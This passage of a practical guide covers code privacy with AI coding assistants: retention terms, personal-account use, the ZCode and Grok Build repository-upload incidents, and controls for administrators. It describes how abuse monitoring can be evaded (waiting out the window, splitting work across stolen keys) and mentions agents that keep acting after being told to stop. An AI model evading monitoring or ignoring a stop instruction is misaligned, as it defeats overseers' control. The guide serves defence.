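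A company's contracts with its clients may settle the question. If a contract forbids the company from passing the client's code to anyone who will store it, a copy in the company's own cloud should be acceptable. If the contract requires the company to delete all copies when the work ends, keeping that copy may be a breach unless the company can erase the client's sessions in time.

EFS also gives the provider's software more access to customer data. Under ordinary ZDR the software processes each request once, but under EFS it can return to the stored conversations and read them together. Customers can log each access to their storage, which shows them when the software read the data but not what it did with it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's system, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argues that such a design is feasible but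 hard to verify. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that ZDR moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

Customers should also find out whether Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged sessions applies under EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the data reaches the customer's storage. But Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content "even with ZDR", and EFS is one of its ZDR arrangements. A company whose work often triggers classifiers, such as a security firm, should get the answer in writing.

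For most companies, though, EFS improves on the June rule. It lets them choose who can read the archive, and they already store equally sensitive code on the same cloud.

### What the wider checks could still miss

Monitoring over a longer period catches more than single-request checks, but it can still miss attacks. An attacker could pause for longer than the monitoring window. Someone with stolen keys from ten companies could split the work among them, and neither provider has explained how its software would connect records held in separate customers' storage. Anthropic's original rule, under which it held all the data itself, was better suited to finding this kind of attack, at least on its own platform. An attacker can also run a model on their own computer, where no provider monitors it.

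The checks can still catch some attackers despite these gaps, because many are careless or impatient. OpenAI also wants to detect AI agents that keep acting after someone has told them to stop, and such an agent may not try to hide. But the gaps weaken the case for requiring every company to store its data, since the most careful attackers are the most likely to avoid detection.

### Fable through Copilot, Cursor and other products

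The 30-day rule applies to covered models wherever customers use them. A Copilot Business customer whose code editor chats are not normally stored should therefore assume that a request to Fable is stored for 30 days, unless GitHub states otherwise. Customers should assume the same if a tool's promise that model companies store nothing, such as Cursor's for Privacy Mode, predates June 2026 or doesn't mention Fable by name.

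Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer the temporary ZDR option to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. It is also working on EFS support for third-party products. Cognition and Factory, which make coding agents, have publicly backed EFS. A company that uses such a product should ask its supplier which arrangement covers each model, because Anthropic makes its promises to the supplier.

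### Companies and people without an exemption

Individuals on personal plans can't get any of these arrangements. Personal Claude plans have never had ZDR, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the same is true of ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A freelancer with an API key has commercial terms and can apply, but may not have a cloud account or a security team to run EFS, which Anthropic worked on with a quarter of the Fortune 100.

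Small firms that never had ZDR are no worse off than before June. They can use Fable on the standard terms, and the 30-day retention period already applied to their API use. A bigger concern for them is whether a client's contract forbids any storage.

If it does, the simplest fallback is another Claude model. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 aren't on the list of covered models, so customers can use them with ZDR, and all three cost less than Fable. In ZDR organisations that can't use Fable, Claude Code hides or disables it in the model menu, and the `best` setting selects Opus. Anthropic can add any future model with similar capabilities to the list, so this fallback may not last.

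A company could also use OpenAI's models under ZDR, but it would need separate approval, which takes time. The same problem could arise there, because OpenAI has the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models.

The remaining option is to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on the company's own hardware. No provider then receives the code, so the company doesn't have to rely on a promise to delete it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 27 GB of memory, plus more for the context, and a single high-end graphics card can provide this. Larger models need several cards or a rented server, but renting a server again gives a supplier access to the code. The company also has to do its own monitoring for problems such as stolen logins and agents that go beyond their instructions, because nobody else would notice them.

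## How price and limits steer code to the wrong account, and how to prevent it

A company can negotiate good terms and still have its code sent under worse ones, because developers choose which account to sign in with, and price and usage limits influence that choice. Some assistants have also uploaded whole repositories in the background, with no sign of it in the price or settings.

### What each way of paying rewards

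Adding a file to a conversation raises the cost of every later request on a metered account but adds nothing to the bill on a flat plan. If a developer adds a 100,000-token folder at the tenth request of the worked Fable 5.2 session, writing it to the cache costs $1.00 and reading it back 90 times costs $1.80, which adds about 30% to the session's $9.15. A 6,000-token file would add 17 cents.

The same folder would have cost $10.25 at Fable 5's June prices. Because cache reads are now cheap, metered billing puts much less pressure on developers to keep files out.

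Where pressure to cut costs remains, it also limits what the provider receives. Most of Anthropic's cost-saving advice has this effect. Asking the assistant to add input validation to one function makes it read fewer files than asking it to "improve this codebase". A hook, a script that runs at a set point in a session, can reduce a 10,000-line log to the lines containing "ERROR" before the model gets it. Subagents are an exception, because they can lower the bill without reducing what the provider receives.

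Usage limits steer code to the wrong account more than the price of a file does. A developer on a standard Team seat might reach the weekly limit on Wednesday afternoon, with a release due on Friday. If the company has turned on usage credits, the developer can run `/usage-credits` to ask an administrator for more, then wait for an answer. Signing in with a personal Max account takes about a minute, and Claude Code carries on in the same folder. If the developer continues the same conversation, everything the assistant read that morning under the company's contract now goes to Anthropic under consumer terms.

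Developers are also tempted to use a personal account when their work account lacks a model they want. Someone who can't use Fable on a standard Team seat, or in an organisation with zero data retention, can get it on a personal Max plan. Companies with the strictest terms may therefore give their developers the most reason to bypass those terms.

### What surveys and telemetry have measured

Four companies published figures on personal accounts in 2026, and all of them sell software to businesses that worry about AI. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, probably has the least to gain from a high number, and it is the only one of the four that asked developers about coding tools. According to Voronoi (2026), a data visualisation site, Sonar surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), all of whom had used AI for work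 in the past year.

The other three measured activity. Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, drew on billions of data movements at 222 companies for its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026). Akamai, a network security company, counted workplace conversations with AI. It has bought LayerX and now sells control over AI use in the browser (Gomez, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, 2026). Harmonic Security analysed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026).

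| Source | What it counted | Share on personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Developers who use GitHub Copilot | At most 22% (78% use a work account) |
| Sonar | Developers who use ChatGPT | About 50% |
| Cyberhaven (2026) | ChatGPT use | 32.3% |
| Cyberhaven | Gemini use | 24.9% |
| Akamai | All workplace AI conversations | 47.11%, plus 14.39% on a work email with a personal licence |
| BriefGlance on Harmonic Security | AI session time | 64.5%, on an unclear base |

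The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Sonar counted people, so someone who used a personal account once counts as much as someone who used it all day. Akamai counted conversations, so heavy users count for more. Harmonic's number could mean that 64.5% of work with AI happens on personal accounts, or that 64.5% of what people do on personal accounts is work, which would be much less alarming.

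None of these sources measured the share of company source code that developers send to coding assistants through personal accounts. An earlier Cyberhaven report has the closest figure for code. It classed 34.8% of the corporate data that employees put into AI tools as sensitive, and source code made up 18.7% of that sensitive data, according to BetaNews' *AI tools present critical data risks in the enterprise*. Sensitive source code was therefore about 6.5% of the corporate data put into AI tools. Multiplying that 6.5% by a personal-account share would assume that developers choose accounts the way other employees do, and Sonar's Copilot figure suggests they don't.

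The published figures also don't show why people use personal accounts. The explanation that limits and missing models push them there is an inference from how the plans work. Habit or a lack of company licences would explain the same numbers. A security vendor's customers aren't a random sample either. They may be more careful than most firms, or they may have bought the software because they had a problem.

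Still, the surveys agree that personal accounts are common at work, and they make up a smaller share for a tool that employers usually buy, such as Copilot, than for ChatGPT. Akamai found the same pattern, with more than 90% of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise on corporate accounts. Akamai's 14.39% is also useful to administrators because a developer can sign in with a company email address and still be on a personal plan, so the address alone doesn't show which contract applies.

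### ZCode, September 2026

ZCode is a desktop coding assistant from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. It had a million users one month after launch and about two million by mid-September, according to a broker's figures in *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026). Strong evidence supports the allegation, mentioned earlier in connection with training data, that ZCode uploaded whole Git histories.

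A developer who writes as ferstar was clearing space on his laptop when he noticed that ZCode's data folder took up more than 700 MB. It contained a 313 MB encrypted file, and a small status file beside it recorded 564 failed attempts to upload that archive. The archive held a commercial project he was working on. In ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, he took the program apart and reconstructed the process:

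- ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload and for an encryption key.
- It packed the project folder, leaving out downloaded dependencies, and encrypted the package.
- It sent the package directly to a storage service on Alibaba's cloud, which then notified Z.ai.

The key that ZCode received could encrypt the archive but not decrypt it. The matching private key stayed on Z.ai's server, so ferstar couldn't open an archive of his own files on his own disk. But ZCode had left a readable list of the 42,411 files in the snapshot. The project's Git data made up 86.6% of the snapshot's size, and current source code and documents about 13%. Git data can include deleted passwords, abandoned branches and the names of internal servers.

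The commercial project never left his machine, probably because the archive was too large. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that a small public repository of 538 files did reach the server in a test. *企业发函追责，智谱 ZCode 事件进入“合规拷问* (杨, 2026) reports that a second developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the analysis and found at least one snapshot that the server had marked as received.

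Two ZCode settings that appeared to stop this did not. ferstar found that one controlled only whether Z.ai trained on the data, and the other only whether the server indexed a snapshot it had already received. ZCode captured the folder before each question and after each task, up to 62 times in one session. When ferstar deleted a waiting package, ZCode made another within half an hour. Z.ai's privacy policy mentioned only the text, files and code that users submitted in conversation, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026).

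Z.ai apologised the same day. It traced the uploads to a code-indexing feature that was on by default after launch and could upload a repository when generating wiki pages about the code. It said it destroyed the data as soon as the pages were ready. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, points out that the company was describing a feature somebody built, although it called it a fixed problem. By then, Z.ai's documentation described the feature as skipping Git files, which doesn't match ferstar's list.

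On 21 September, Z.ai published ZCode's source code and said that version 3.14.0 had removed the wiki feature and the upload mechanism. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone. Z.ai also brought in two outside reviewers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, found no data in the storage area, and the security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted it. Z.ai says it never trained on the code.

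These checks are good evidence about the new version but weak evidence about the months before it. An empty storage area doesn't show who opened the files while they were there. As of 24 September, Z.ai had not disclosed the full audit reports or whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). The published code also has only two entries in its history, so outsiders can't see when Z.ai added the upload feature or how it changed.

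Some accusations were overstated. Chengming Technology, a customer, complained that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, including database passwords. It later withdrew the complaint, citing "wrong evidence" (Smith, 2026, *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo*).

Companies reacted faster than the auditors. One founder, whose firm of about a dozen employees had moved its main work to Z.ai's model in August, banned ZCode. Another company blocked ZCode and, for a time, the cloud service that received the uploads. Z.ai also announced an option that stops its model platform from storing prompts or outputs, but 古月 notes that the option excludes batch processing and file management.

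As 杨 observes, the person who clicks "agree" is a developer, while the employer and its clients bear the loss if the code leaks.

Grok Build, xAI's command-line assistant, had a similar problem before ZCode. In July 2026 a researcher who uses the name Cerblab showed that, on an ordinary consumer login, it uploaded every tracked file and the Git history, including files it hadn't read (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*). Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads, because that setting controlled training, not uploading (The Hacker News, 2026). xAI then disabled the uploads.

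### Accounts, models and sign-in

An organisation should start by writing down which accounts developers may use, with which tools and models, and for which repositories. This can be short: Washington State University's rule on Copilot, mentioned earlier, fits in a paragraph. The rule should also cover what developers do when they reach a usage limit, since that is when they are most likely to break it. Such rules usually fail because people don't know them. One quick way to check is to ask five developers which account they would use if they reached their seat's limit today. If they give three different answers, the rule needs rewriting.

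The next step is to make the wrong account hard to use. Claude Code and Codex can both restrict sign-in through a settings file that the company installs on every machine. The settings have been `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` in Claude Code, and `forced_login_method` and `forced_chatgpt_workspace_id` in Codex. Names and behaviour change between versions, so an administrator should check the current documentation and then try to get around the restriction:

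- Sign in with a personal account on a company laptop.
- Put a personal API key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and start Claude Code.
- Open the provider's website in a browser and paste in some harmless code.
- Repeat all of this on a phone's hotspot.

The last two attempts will often succeed, because a setting in one tool doesn't control the browser or other tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered business customers a network control for this. The company's proxy labels each request with the permitted organisation, and the provider refuses sign-ins to any other. The control works only while traffic passes through the proxy, so it doesn't cover a laptop on a hotspot unless the company forces all traffic through a VPN.

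Personal plans registered to work email addresses need a separate check. The finance department can search expense claims for payments to Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor. An administrator can search company mailboxes for their receipts and for the welcome messages that usually follow sign-up for a free account.

Usage data can reveal the remaining cases, because Claude Code's token export covers any account used on the laptop, while the provider's reports cover only the company's account. If the export shows two million tokens from a laptop in a week and the provider's reports show none for that developer, the developer is signed in to another account.

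### A gateway or a cloud platform

Sending all requests through a company gateway takes the choice of account away from the developer. The gateway holds the API key, so there is no key on the laptop to copy or replace. Anthropic offers a self-hosted gateway, the Claude apps gateway, with usage figures and spending limits for each user. Several large companies have used LiteLLM, an open-source alternative. Anthropic says it isn't affiliated with LiteLLM and hasn't audited it for security.

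Using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's platform or Microsoft Foundry has a similar effect, because developers sign in with the company's cloud account. Anthropic's own dashboards don't cover this use, so the company has to collect usage data itself.

A gateway can fail unnoticed in two ways. A developer can bypass it by connecting the assistant directly to the provider. An administrator can test for this by blocking direct connections to the provider from company laptops and seeing whose assistant stops working. The gateway may also keep a copy of every prompt. A company that negotiates zero retention with Anthropic but logs full requests on its own server for a year has restored most of the risk, so it should check whether prompts are being stored by searching the gateway's logs for a sentence sent the day before.

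A gateway wouldn't have stopped ZCode, because the archives went directly to a storage service instead of through the address that handled the model's requests.

### Files the assistant should not read

Most assistants let developers list files the assistant shouldn't read, but the list works only where the tool checks it. In 2025, Cursor's documentation warned that `.cursorignore` didn't apply to commands the agent ran in the terminal, and GitHub's documentation warned that Copilot's content exclusion didn't cover its agent mode or command-line tool. A Claude Code rule against reading `.env` has the same weakness, because a test script can still load the file and print its contents.

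Background uploads may include files on the exclusion list. Grok Build uploaded repositories even when users had told it not to access certain files, according to OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary. The list also doesn't cover old versions of files in the Git history.

Companies can test an exclusion list by putting an invented key in an excluded file, then asking the assistant to read the file, print it with a shell command, and run a script that prints it. They can then search the gateway's log for the key. If it appears after the shell command or the script, as is likely, the list prevents little more than accidental exposure.

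Keeping real secrets out of the project folder is safer. A secret manager can supply a key to the program when it runs, and developers can use test credentials that don't give access to anything important. Developers should also replace any key that has ever been in a commit. A hook that strips strings resembling keys from command output adds some protection, though it will miss ordinary passwords.

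### Telemetry, reports and outgoing traffic

Claude Code contacts outside services for purposes other than running the model. These were the switches Anthropic listed in May 2026:

| Traffic | What it contains | Switch | Default on Bedrock, Google and Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, but no code or file paths | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Off |
| Error reports | Operational errors | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` | Off |
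| Bug reports | The full conversation, including code | `DISABLE_BUG_COMMAND` | Off |
| Session surveys | A rating | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` | On |

Only bug reports routinely carry code, so if a company sets only one switch, it should be the one that disables them. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns off all four kinds of nonessential traffic. The bug report command has been called both `/bug` and `/feedback`, and the variable that disables it has been renamed too, so an administrator who sets it should then try both commands to check that they are disabled. A common mistake is to set the variable in one developer's terminal instead of the shared settings file, which leaves an assistant started from the code editor unaffected.

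Switches like these work only if the vendor honours them, so companies also need to monitor what leaves the network. The largest request in the worked session holds about 240,000 tokens, or roughly 1 MB of text, while ZCode's stuck archive was 313 MB. An alert for any single upload above 20 MB would catch an archive like that without being triggered by ordinary use. But ferstar's small test repository compressed to about 15 KB, too small for a size limit to catch. A list of permitted destinations would have caught that upload, because it went to a storage address that the assistant had no obvious reason to contact.

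ZCode had already encrypted the contents, so inspecting them wouldn't have helped here. Blocking a whole cloud provider, as one company did, also cuts off unrelated services that store files there.

A company can test the alert by sending a 50 MB dummy file from a laptop to an unlisted storage address and timing how long someone takes to call. Claude Code cloud sessions sometimes upload a package of the repository for legitimate reasons, so the security team should decide in advance whether to permit them.

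A new assistant is worth testing before it touches private code, and again after major updates. Someone can run it for a week on a spare machine with a public repository, list every address it contacts and check how its data folder grows. 杨 reports that ZCode's release notes of 16 September, two days before ferstar published, mentioned reducing the memory used by snapshot uploads. Z.ai later deleted the line.

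### Enough usage that nobody needs a workaround

Besides the controls above, which make a personal account harder to use, a sufficient budget removes one reason to want one. For the 40 developers in the earlier example, a pool of $50 each comes to $2,000 a month, enough for about 218 extra sessions like the worked example on Fable 5.2, or 336 on Opus 5.5. Few teams would use it all every month, and apart from any prepaid balance, credits are charged only when used.

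The speed of approving credits matters as much as the amount. Claude Code sends a member's request for credits to an administrator only from an interactive session. Under Remote Control, or in a script that uses `claude -p`, the command only tells the user to run it in an interactive session. Approval the next morning comes too late, because the developer has had all evening to find another account. An administrator can test this by having a colleague ask for credits at four on a Friday afternoon and measuring the wait. A better arrangement lets members draw on credits automatically up to a modest personal cap and requires approval only above it.

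Some limits come from the organisation's own settings. On API accounts, Anthropic suggests that a company of 200 users allow about 20,000 tokens per minute for each user, or four million in total, and more for events such as live training, when everyone works at once. If a company sets this limit too low, its developers will have to wait even when there is money left in the budget.

If a manager circulates a ranking of developers by AI spending, those at the top also have a reason to move long jobs to their own subscriptions. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would show up as AI use on developers' laptops with no matching record in the company's account.

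The company's rule should also cover models missing from its account, because developers told only that a model is "not available" may look for it elsewhere. If some repositories may go to Fable under 30-day retention, the company can enable the model in a separate workspace and list those repositories in the rule. If none may, the company should say so and name the best permitted model.

### Working alone

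A freelancer has no administrator and no proxy, but can do most of what matters in an hour:

- Check the signed-in account before the first session on each client's code, and delete old API keys from the shell's settings.
- Use a separate login on the computer for client work, so that a personal assistant account can't open those files by accident.
- Keep credentials outside the project folder and replace any that have ever been in a commit.
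- Set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, and don't file bug reports from client sessions.
- After installing a new assistant, look at the size of its data folder and at the addresses it contacts. A free network monitor is enough for this.
- Keep a small prepaid balance on the account whose terms suit the client, so that reaching a limit at night doesn't lead to whichever free tool is closest.

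If a tool turns out to be packing up a project, removing the tool is better than deleting the packages, because ZCode rebuilt them after they were deleted. As a stopgap, ferstar locked the folder so that ZCode could no longer write to it.
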